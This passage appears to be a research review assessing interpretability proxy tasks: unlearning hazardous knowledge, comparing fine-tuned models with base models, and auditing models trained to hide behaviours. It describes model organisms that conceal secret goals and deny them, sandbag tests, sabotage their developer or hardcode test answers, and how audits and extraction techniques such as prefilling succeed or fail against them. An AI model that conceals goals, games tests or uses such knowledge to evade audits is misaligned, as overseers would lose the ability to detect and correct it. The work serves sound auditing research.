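for every kind of retraining a determined attacker could afford, with all detectors and clamps switched off. Controls are expensive for real hazardous knowledge. They are cheap in TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about invented authors and then make it forget some of them, because they can train a second model without those authors. But Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on knowledge added by fine-tuning overestimate how robust unlearning is. The better ground truth therefore comes at the cost of realism.

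### Whether the task favours interpretability

Marks's argument implies that interpretability has little advantage on unlearning as researchers usually score it, because the developer has labelled examples of the unwanted knowledge and an automatic way to grade the result. The methods in *SAUL* already reduce a model's accuracy on WMDP to chance by optimising the weights. A company that offers the model only through its own service can also run a classifier and refuse the requests it flags.

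Defenders of interpretability can reply that ordinary training hides knowledge without removing it. If researchers could find where a model stores the knowledge, they might be able to delete it permanently. Permanent deletion matters most for models with public weights, where the developer cannot enforce a filter. The retraining-resistant method in *SAUL* results in low MMLU accuracy, which suggests that existing techniques could be improved.

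The most direct evidence comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on the WMDP biology questions to imitate an attacker who can retrain a model through a company's service but cannot switch off its guardrails. The RMU model quickly regained its accuracy. With the guardrails active during fine-tuning, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes through the data, then rose. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the model had to build new circuits because it could not reuse the old ones. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the guardrails' clamps disrupted the model's activations on biology questions, which would slow any learning from them. Unlike Deeb and Roger's design, the experiment cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned answers, because the attacker trained on the test questions.

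It is also unclear whether SAEs can locate narrow knowledge. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain why ordinary SAEs may miss it. In a simplified model, the reconstruction error is

error = Σ E_j(1 − C_j)

where E_j is the average squared size of concept j's contribution to the activations and C_j is the share of it that the SAE captures. Capturing a large, common concept reduces the error far more than capturing facts about one person. In one model, the three main directions of background activity had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the target activations once the researchers had subtracted the background. Zehavi and colleagues therefore trained an SAE to separate the target from other text as well as to reconstruct activations. On TOFU it did much better than standard SAEs and was competitive with RMU. It too works by subtracting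 features while the model runs, and they do not claim that it deletes anything from the weights.

Better localisation may still lead to durable removal, but these SAE methods don't test that, because none of them deletes the knowledge it locates. A convincing experiment would use an SAE to choose which weights to change, discard the SAE, and then run Deeb and Roger's test.

### Verdict on the five criteria

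| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Partly met | The answer key shows whether the model answers correctly, but not whether the knowledge is still in its weights. The criterion is met only if the goal is to control the model's answers. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Not met | Developers have labelled hazardous text, and ordinary fine-tuning reaches chance on WMDP. Removal that survives retraining is harder, but the usual score does not measure it. |
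| Safety relevance | Partly met | The target use is preventing misuse. A filter that answers "I don't know" passes the test and may suffice for a model behind a company's service, but it fails once the weights are public. |
| Realism | Partly met | The knowledge comes from ordinary pre-training. However, most of the SAE experiments use models of one or two billion parameters, and the results carry over only if multiple-choice accuracy predicts what a model would reveal to a malicious user. |
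| Sensitivity to understanding | Not met | A topic classifier with a fixed reply can score well without any account of how the model stores or uses the knowledge. |

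## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Developers who try to make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge know what they want to change and can test for it with prepared questions. But fine-tuning often has unintended effects too. For example, tests of coding ability would not have revealed that models trained on insecure code had also become hostile. *Model diffing* means comparing two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, to find such effects.

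To turn model diffing into a proxy task, researchers give an investigator both models, withhold the training data, and ask what the fine-tuning changed. This task stands in for catching an unintended change before a company releases a new version of its model.

The task has a known-answer version and an open version. In the known-answer version, the fine-tuned model is a model organism, so researchers can compare the investigator's report with what they trained into it. In the open version, both models are real releases, such as successive versions of a commercial chatbot, and nobody, including the company that trained them, has a complete list of the differences to check the report against.

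### Crosscoders and false "new" features

A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. The models share one set of latents, but each latent i has a separate direction in each model, bᵢ in the base model and fᵢ in the fine-tuned one. If the length of bᵢ is almost zero and that of fᵢ is not, the latent seems to represent something that fine-tuning introduced.

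The sparsity penalty can produce this pattern when nothing new has appeared. If hᵢ is the activation of latent i, the penalty is

λ Σ hᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

Consider a simplified case in which the latent has an activation of 1 and its concept contributes an amount s to the base model's activations. Training then chooses the length of bᵢ that minimises (s − ‖bᵢ‖)² + λ‖bᵢ‖, which is

‖bᵢ‖ = max(0, s − λ/2)

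A concept weaker than λ/2 in the base model therefore gets a length of zero. Anyone reading the crosscoder would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, even though the base model contains it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses artefacts of the sparsity penalty and proposes improvements to the method.

### Reading activation differences

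A much simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they calculated the average difference for each of the first five token positions j:

δⱼ = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j)]

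They then turned these differences into words with a technique called Patchscope. They inserted a difference into a prompt whose pattern makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model produced. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also used the difference as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. When they asked a model trained to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer was about "cozy cat coffee".

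Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms of 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees.
- 6 had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.
- 6 played a game in which the user has to guess a secret word.
- 1 had learned to love cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers.

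The investigator was an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and it could send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model with access to the truth graded the agent's report from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a report that named only the topic received a 2, and higher grades required specific facts. Agents without the tool received unsteered answers to the same 20 requests that the researchers used for steering.

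| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A tool's *uplift* is the gain in score from giving the tool to an investigator. At grade 2 the uplift was 52 percentage points, even though the agent without the tool could send ten times as many prompts.

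The uplift at grade 4 is clearly large but harder to quantify. One organism out of 33 is 3%, so the 1% can't be a share of organisms like the other figures in the table. Minder and colleagues claim that the tool makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but that multiple is unreliable because it appears to come from dividing 30% by this 1%.

The agents without the tool could only chat with the models. They did very well on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed the game. For the models trained on synthetic documents, a stronger black-box baseline would have been to generate text from each model with an almost empty prompt, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did to extract poisoned training data. If a model reproduced its false documents this way, an investigator would not need its activations to find them.

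### Why the traces are easy to read

Surprisingly, activations on unrelated text reveal a fine-tuning topic such as cake. Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting was the cause. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its training loss by assigning higher probability to cake-related words, whatever the preceding text.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text and removed the part of the change that lay along δ. With v as δ scaled to length 1, the fine-tuned model continued with

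h′ = h_fine-tuned − [v · (h_fine-tuned − h_base)]v

Replacing the direction increased the prediction error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the direction had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary text, the error fell in two of the models, as expected if the direction came from overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the direction had about the same effect as replacing unrelated directions, so the result for that model is unclear.

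The obvious remedy is to make the training data less uniform by mixing in ordinary web texts. In tests with 40,000 synthetic documents and up to 80,000 web texts, adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. Some of this signal was lost because the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents likewise weakened both the traces and the false facts. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which had reduced emergent misalignment, did little to remove the traces.

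Two further comparisons show how unusual the narrow training is. In the first, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training instead of the chat model, so the activation differences also included everything the model learned in chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly, because the narrow topic still stood out. In the second, they looked for traces of chat training and found few or none.

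The 91% therefore largely reflects how researchers make model organisms. A company's usual training data covers thousands of topics, so a tool that depends on one constant topic has little to detect in a model trained on that data. Minder and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the organism still learns its intended behaviour.

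### Diff Mining

If a faint preference for certain words survives the mixing, it may still be visible in the model's predictions. A *logit* is the score that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the logits of the two models. For a token t after a text x, the difference is

Δ(t, x) = logit_fine-tuned(t, x) − logit_base(t, x)

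With the default settings, the method calculates Δ at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it. For example, one model had learned never to say its secret word, "smile", but the ranking contained "selfies", "emojis" and "photographers".

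Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with activation differences on models trained with up to two ordinary texts per synthetic document. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents given its tokens received higher grades. Mixing in ordinary texts still weakened Diff Mining's signal. It also often moved pornographic words up the ranking, perhaps because web text restored vocabulary that earlier training had suppressed.

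The comparison favoured Diff Mining in two ways. It used only one family of organisms, Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the false baking facts, and it read the activation differences with the *logit lens*, which passes them directly through the model's output layer. Minder and colleagues had found the logit lens less informative than Patchscope. Diff Mining is probably more robust to mixing, but its advantage could be smaller against the full version of the older method.

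A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to believe 52 false claims about which answers reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate" matched the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Using other reference texts turned up more related tokens. With multilingual text, Diff Mining found colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

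This result is promising, but Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had. The ranking also included "for", "with" and "population", and an investigator without the list would have to guess which words mattered. Even the right word gives only a topic, so the investigator could not tell from "chocolate" that the model holds a belief about reward models, although the many variants of "AI" at the top of the ranking would suggest where to look.

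Training on several topics mixes their words together in one ranking. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arranged the largest positive differences in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH

where no entry is negative. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, this produced a baking group and a programming group. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A developer worried about unintended changes might find this useful, but the fragments are also a trace of the way the researchers wrote their training data.

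Diff Mining uses only logits, not activations, though outsiders often can't get the full logits of a commercial model. The method's success means an investigator can do well on these model organisms without examining how the model computes its answers.

### Two chat models and no answer key

The open version avoids artificial training but is harder to score. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' written answers. Both models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

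The language-model method improves on an earlier technique. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The SAE method runs the answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds the SAE features that activate more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses. The SAE method therefore analyses the text of the answers, not the activations of the models being compared.

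To measure *generalisation*, Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts. A language-model judge, which did not know what the hypothesis predicted, decided which of the two answers showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. If n₊ is the number of pairs on which the judge chose the predicted model, n₋ the number on which it chose the other, and n the total, then

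frequency = (n₊ + n₋) / n

accuracy = n₊ / (n₊ + n₋)

The score in earlier work is equivalent to (n₊ − n₋) / n, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). It gives 0.1 both to a difference that appears in 10% of cases and always points to the right model, and to one that appears in every case but points to the right model only 55% of the time. A developer looking for rare harmful behaviour would want to distinguish the two, so measuring frequency and accuracy separately is an improvement.

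Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for *interestingness* and *abstraction level*. Interestingness is the hypothesis's value to a practitioner if true, and abstraction level runs from single tokens to general behaviour. A higher abstraction level is not always better, since a hypothesis like "gives better answers" is too vague to act on.

Kempf and colleagues first used two model organisms. One was a Qwen model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's version of this hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the language-model method showed that the answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

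The other organism, a Gemma model, had learned to assume that its user is a woman. Neither method found this. They instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The model showed the assumption when the researchers asked it what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to eliciting it. Even on those, the fine-tuned model assumed a female user no more often than the base model.

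These side effects were real, and each method's hypotheses averaged above 87% accuracy for both organisms. In an open comparison, the scores would have looked excellent and nobody would have known that the main change was missing. The new measures assess only the differences that a method reports, not those it misses. Testing the same method on organisms with known answers, as Kempf and colleagues did, partly makes up for this.

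Their truly open comparison used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. Both methods showed that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the SAE method described pipe and hyphen characters. The finding was correct but trivial, and it was rated 1 out of 5 for interestingness.

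Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform comparably overall, with the language-model method producing more abstract hypotheses. This is fair, although the SAE method had higher average accuracy on the Gemini models (72.3% against 63.4%). The measurements also depend heavily on one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also used in writing both methods' hypotheses. In judging which answers assumed a female user, it gave opposite verdicts on two answers that both contained the phrase "especially for women".

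The result is evidence against using an SAE to analyse a chatbot's answers when a language model can read them instead. It does not show whether access to the compared models' activations would help. Kempf and colleagues think such access could plausibly have exposed the assumption about gender.

### Rebuilding the difference

Another way to score an explanation without an answer key is to build something from it. If someone is right that fine-tuning added a few specific components, adding those components to the base model should reproduce the fine-tuned model's performance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2026) calls this *constructive model diffing*.

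They applied it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They hypothesized that the base model can already perform steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training teaches it when to use them. They doubted that a crosscoder could capture this change, because knowing when to coordinate several kinds of step may not correspond to individual features.

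The construction has three parts:

1. A very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents in the final versions, sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's output into categories. A language model names each category.
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would have written. A small network sets the strength.
3. The base model then solves new problems with the reasoning model running alongside. When the two disagree about the next token, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activations and selects a category, and the researchers apply its vector to the base model.

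If A is accuracy on a set of problems, the score for this hybrid is

recovered = (A_hybrid − A_base) / (A_reasoning − A_base)

The table shows results on 500 mathematics problems for three reasoning models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
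| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but that average includes QwQ-32B, which was not trained purely by imitation. Without it, the average is about 8.5%. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

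A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hybrid uses the reasoning model throughout. A hybrid that copied the reasoning model's top-ranked token wherever the base model's differed would reproduce the reasoning model's output and recover the entire gap without explaining anything. Venhoff and colleagues argue that their hybrid cannot work this way, because it has only a handful of vectors and, for the models trained by reinforcement learning, steers just 5% to 12% of tokens.

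The control experiments support this argument. On two models, the full construction recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The score therefore depends on the categories and vectors, but not on the categories' names. The hybrid would have performed identically if a language model had labelled "checking a result" as "setting a subgoal".

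Low scores are ambiguous too. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid may fail either because training created new abilities or because the researchers did not find good enough vectors.

Rebuilding can score an explanation of a real model's training, unlike implanting an answer or judging written hypotheses. However, researchers have to know beforehand which ability to measure. The method could help explain why a new model is better at mathematics, but it would not alert a company to a change that nobody had thought to test for.

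### Verdict on the five criteria

| Criterion | Known-answer version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | Met. The researchers chose the training data and can write the grading rubric in advance, although it will not list side effects. | Not met. Researchers can check each reported difference, but nobody can count the ones a method misses. |
| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Partly met. Developers could train a detector on organisms of their own, so the criterion is met only if the test organisms differ from those. | Met. Nobody can label examples of a change that nobody has described. Prompting a language model to compare answers still works as well as the SAE method. |
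| Safety relevance | Partly met. A method that detects one constant topic passes and would fail on broadly trained models, so the verdict holds only for organisms without such a trace. | Partly met. The task is almost identical to the target use, but a method that reports only harmless changes in formatting can score well. It is relevant only if the prompts could reveal a dangerous change. |
| Realism | Partly met. Narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. The criterion is met only if researchers mix in enough ordinary data to remove them and the behaviour survives. | Met. The models are real releases and the prompts come from real users. |
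| Sensitivity to understanding | Not met. A list of words whose logits rose can identify the topic without any account of the model's computation. | Not met. A language model that only reads the answers performs comparably to the SAE method. Rebuilding the difference comes closer, but copying tokens would earn a perfect score. |

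## Discovering a behaviour a model has been trained to hide

Researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour, goal or secret and to deny it when asked. An investigator, either a person or another language model, then has to identify what is hidden. The task imitates *alignment auditing*, in which a developer searches a model for harmful or unintended tendencies before releasing it. Auditing can be harder than model diffing because the auditor may have no base model for comparison, and the model may have been trained to deny what the auditor is looking for.

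### Concealment and scoring

Models often admit to a behaviour that researchers have just trained into them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours. Before any concealment training, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned it from example conversations. When a model confesses readily, an investigator can discover the behaviour by asking, so finding it is no evidence that an interpretability tool works.

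Sheshadri and colleagues used one language model to extract confessions and another to rewrite the revealing answers so that they gave nothing away. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. They report that confession rates fell after KTO to about 2% for the models taught from documents and 1% for those taught from conversations.

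Scoring is simple when the secret is a single word, because a guess is either right or wrong. For a behaviour such as flattering the user, researchers usually have a language model grade the investigator's report, as in model diffing. In AuditBench, the investigator submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches. This is lenient, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

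### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The model believed false claims about what reward models prefer, as did the Llama model on which Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining. It acted on these claims, and the researchers trained it never to admit doing so. The teams had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them.

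Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, whereas the team that failed could only query the model. Because that team lacked both, the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

SAEs at first seemed to be the best tool for part of the investigation, but Marks later reported that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words and doesn't use the audited model, so this result suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. Marks concluded that interpretability beats other methods on fewer problems than he had thought, because training data had turned out to be easier to understand without it.

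Semantic search works only if the training data describe what the investigator is looking for. The game's training data did, because the researchers had taught the model its beliefs through documents that stated them. A goal that emerged from trial and error during training might not appear in any document. The baseline is a good reason to doubt that the game demonstrated a need for SAEs, but it doesn't show that semantic search would find such a goal.

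The game is also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer cannot play again. Researchers at Anthropic replaced the human teams with language-model agents, one of which found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). Taylor and colleagues ran another game with human teams in 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

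### Extracting secret knowledge

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built a smaller and more repeatable test. They trained three kinds of model:

- The *Taboo* models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- The *side constraint* model followed a second instruction hidden in its prompt in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.
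- The *user gender* models gave advice suited to a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

The investigator was a small language model that received one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one tool. The white-box tools included the logit lens, descriptions of active SAE features, and a list of the vocabulary tokens whose internal representations were most similar to the secret-keeper's activations.

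The two strongest black-box techniques exploited gaps in the concealment training. *Prefilling* writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. *User persona sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Cywiński and colleagues call these techniques black-box because they don't need activations. However, many chat services don't allow them, so an outside auditor might need special access.

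The table shows the investigator's success when the prompts asked for the secret directly. For the hidden instruction, success is measured as the average similarity between the true instruction and the best of five guesses.

| Information added to the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4% | 66.2% |
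| Tokens similar to the activations | 2.8% | 52.2% | 57.9% |
| SAE feature descriptions | 1.4% | 26.3% | 87.0% |
| Prefilling | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| User persona sampling | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

A black-box technique did best on all three secrets. Almost every technique failed on the secret word, an English word that training had strongly suppressed. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. A different problem for the white-box tools was that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may contain little trace of it.

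The white-box tools looked much better when the investigator saw an ordinary request for a hint and the model's reply. Success on the secret word rose from 42% without a tool to 84% with the logit lens. Tokens from the original model's activations lowered success to 19%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuned model. The logit lens helps because it can detect the word in the model's activations even when the model never writes it. In an earlier study of such models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), one model gave hints about the word "smile" without writing it, while the logit lens assigned the word a high probability in layers 30 to 37.

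Finding the secret word in Taboo is a weak test because the hints are meant to reveal it. A small investigator could guess the word from a single hint 42% of the time. One training example describes a substance linked to Olympic victory and wedding rings. A stronger investigator, or one that could ask for a few more hints, would probably need no tool. The paper introducing Pando, a later benchmark, objects to such tests because a white-box tool can appear to help find an answer that prompting alone would have recovered.

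The hidden instruction has a similar weakness. Cywiński and colleagues chose an investigator that could not decode Base64, because one with that ability would have read the instruction straight from the prompt. The difficulty therefore comes from a restriction that no real audit would impose. The user's gender is the best test of the three. The advice often looks harmless, and without a tool the investigator did no better than chance. SAE descriptions clearly helped, but prefilling helped more.

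These results also depend on a correction to the training data. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated conversations. The white-box tools were then unrealistically effective on Taboo, because the training had left the kind of constant trace that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models. For the final versions, the researchers included ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related data.

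### Activation oracles

An SAE or the logit lens gives the investigator a list of words or descriptions to interpret. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it would examine.

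The oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable strength. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples to train their oracles on three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the tokens whose activations the oracles received. They took all the training activations from the original model, then tested whether the oracles could also read activations from models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets.

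On the secret word, an oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the hidden instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier tools and about 97% for user persona sampling. The comparison on the secret word may not be exact, because Karvonen and colleagues describe 20 Taboo models, while the earlier results they used as baselines are averages over three.

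An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the prompt's text from the activations, which is known as *text inversion*, rather than by detecting what the model is hiding. An auditor who already has the prompt would learn nothing from such an answer. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models named the right favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, so they were recovering some knowledge from outside the prompt, though not much.

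Text inversion is harder to rule out for the hidden instruction. The prompt contains the instruction in Base64, and the original model could already decode some Base64, so an oracle built from that model might recover the instruction without finding anything that secret-keeping training added.

The oracles often guess wrongly, and they were not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems that make current oracles hard to use, and adds that nobody can verify whether an answer is faithful to the activations. An oracle also doesn't explain how it reached its answer. Karvonen and colleagues call this approach "black-box interpretability" and acknowledge that it gives up the ability to trace mechanisms.

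### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench tests whether tools help on a wider range of hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of the two ways of teaching it and the two kinds of concealment training.

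The investigator was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It audited each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, one of which was chat alone.

The most successful tools were *scaffolded* versions of black-box techniques, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. One black-box technique is text completion, where the target continues a passage of plain text outside any conversation. The test also included Petri, an automated auditor that conducts long conversations based on written scenarios.

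| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, which were taught the behaviour from documents and trained by imitation to conceal it. The five tools raised the agent's success rate on this group from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

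The design limits what this ranking shows about interpretability. Scaffolded text completion did best on models taught from documents, reaching 86.6% on the easiest group, and it matches the format of their training. Like the scanner that extracts poisoned training examples, the technique may work partly by making a model reproduce training text, in this case documents about itself. If no document described a hidden goal, the model would have no such text to reproduce.

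The other limitation is that the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always used activations from the same 50 general prompts, while the scaffolded tools could test many situations and accept hints from the agent. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, for example, activations on a general question may contain no sign of it. A fairer comparison would let the second language model choose the prompts for the white-box tools too.

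### Why useful evidence does not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that agents underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolding helped largely because it made these calls for the agent.

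A tool can also draw the agent away from a better strategy. With access to Petri's summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them.

Even relevant evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. SAEs worked better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Their features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. It succeeded in 14 runs with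 an activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

A low score in AuditBench may therefore reflect a weak agent as much as a weak tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on scaffolding. The combined score for tool and agent is still the relevant one for a developer who needs an audit today, because evidence can only prevent a bad release if someone interprets it correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether an SAE contains the right information should also look at the test without an agent.

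### False confessions

Marks points out that a user can usually tell when a jailbreak has made a model give instructions for building a bomb, but when a technique gets a model to state a secret goal, the statement may be false. For example, prefilling the answer with "My secret is:" can lead any model to make up a secret, whether or not it has one.

In AuditBench, honesty steering often made models admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads. Its success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% when it only chatted with the models. The researchers could tell that these confessions were false only because they knew what they had implanted.

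Suppose a share p of models hide a goal. A technique produces a confession from a share h of those models, and from a share f of the models with nothing to hide. The probability that a model which confesses really has a hidden goal is then

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose an investigator reports a hidden goal in 95% of the models that have one and 10% of the models that don't, and one model in 100 has one (the numbers are invented). When the investigator reports a hidden goal, the probability that the model has one is only about 9%. In a test where every model has a secret, that probability is 100%, however high the false alarm rate. All the fine-tuned models in AuditBench and in the study by Cywiński and colleagues have something to hide, so their success rates don't measure false alarms. A better test would include models trained just as extensively but without a secret, and let the investigator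 report that it had found nothing.

An auditor can check some confessions by turning them into predictions and testing those. In AuditBench, scaffolded user sampling made one model write messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different laboratories, and found that it gave only positive feedback to those from Anthropic. Cywiński and colleagues used 400 two-option questions with gender-dependent answers to confirm that their gender models had learned the secret. An auditor could use such questions to check a confession about gender. But there may be no safe way to test a confession that the model plans to commit sabotage when nobody is watching.

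### From planted secrets to real models

Developers already use such methods on real models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested the company's auditing procedure on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Including harmless models improved the design, but with only two of them, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result supports using the audit to find open sabotage but gives little evidence about whether it would catch a model that hides it.

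In a real audit, nobody tells the investigator that there is exactly one behaviour to find. Even in AuditBench, the answer key is incomplete. Because of an error in the training data, many of the original KTO models sometimes kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers found this fault in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who had reported the fault would have been right but would have received no credit.

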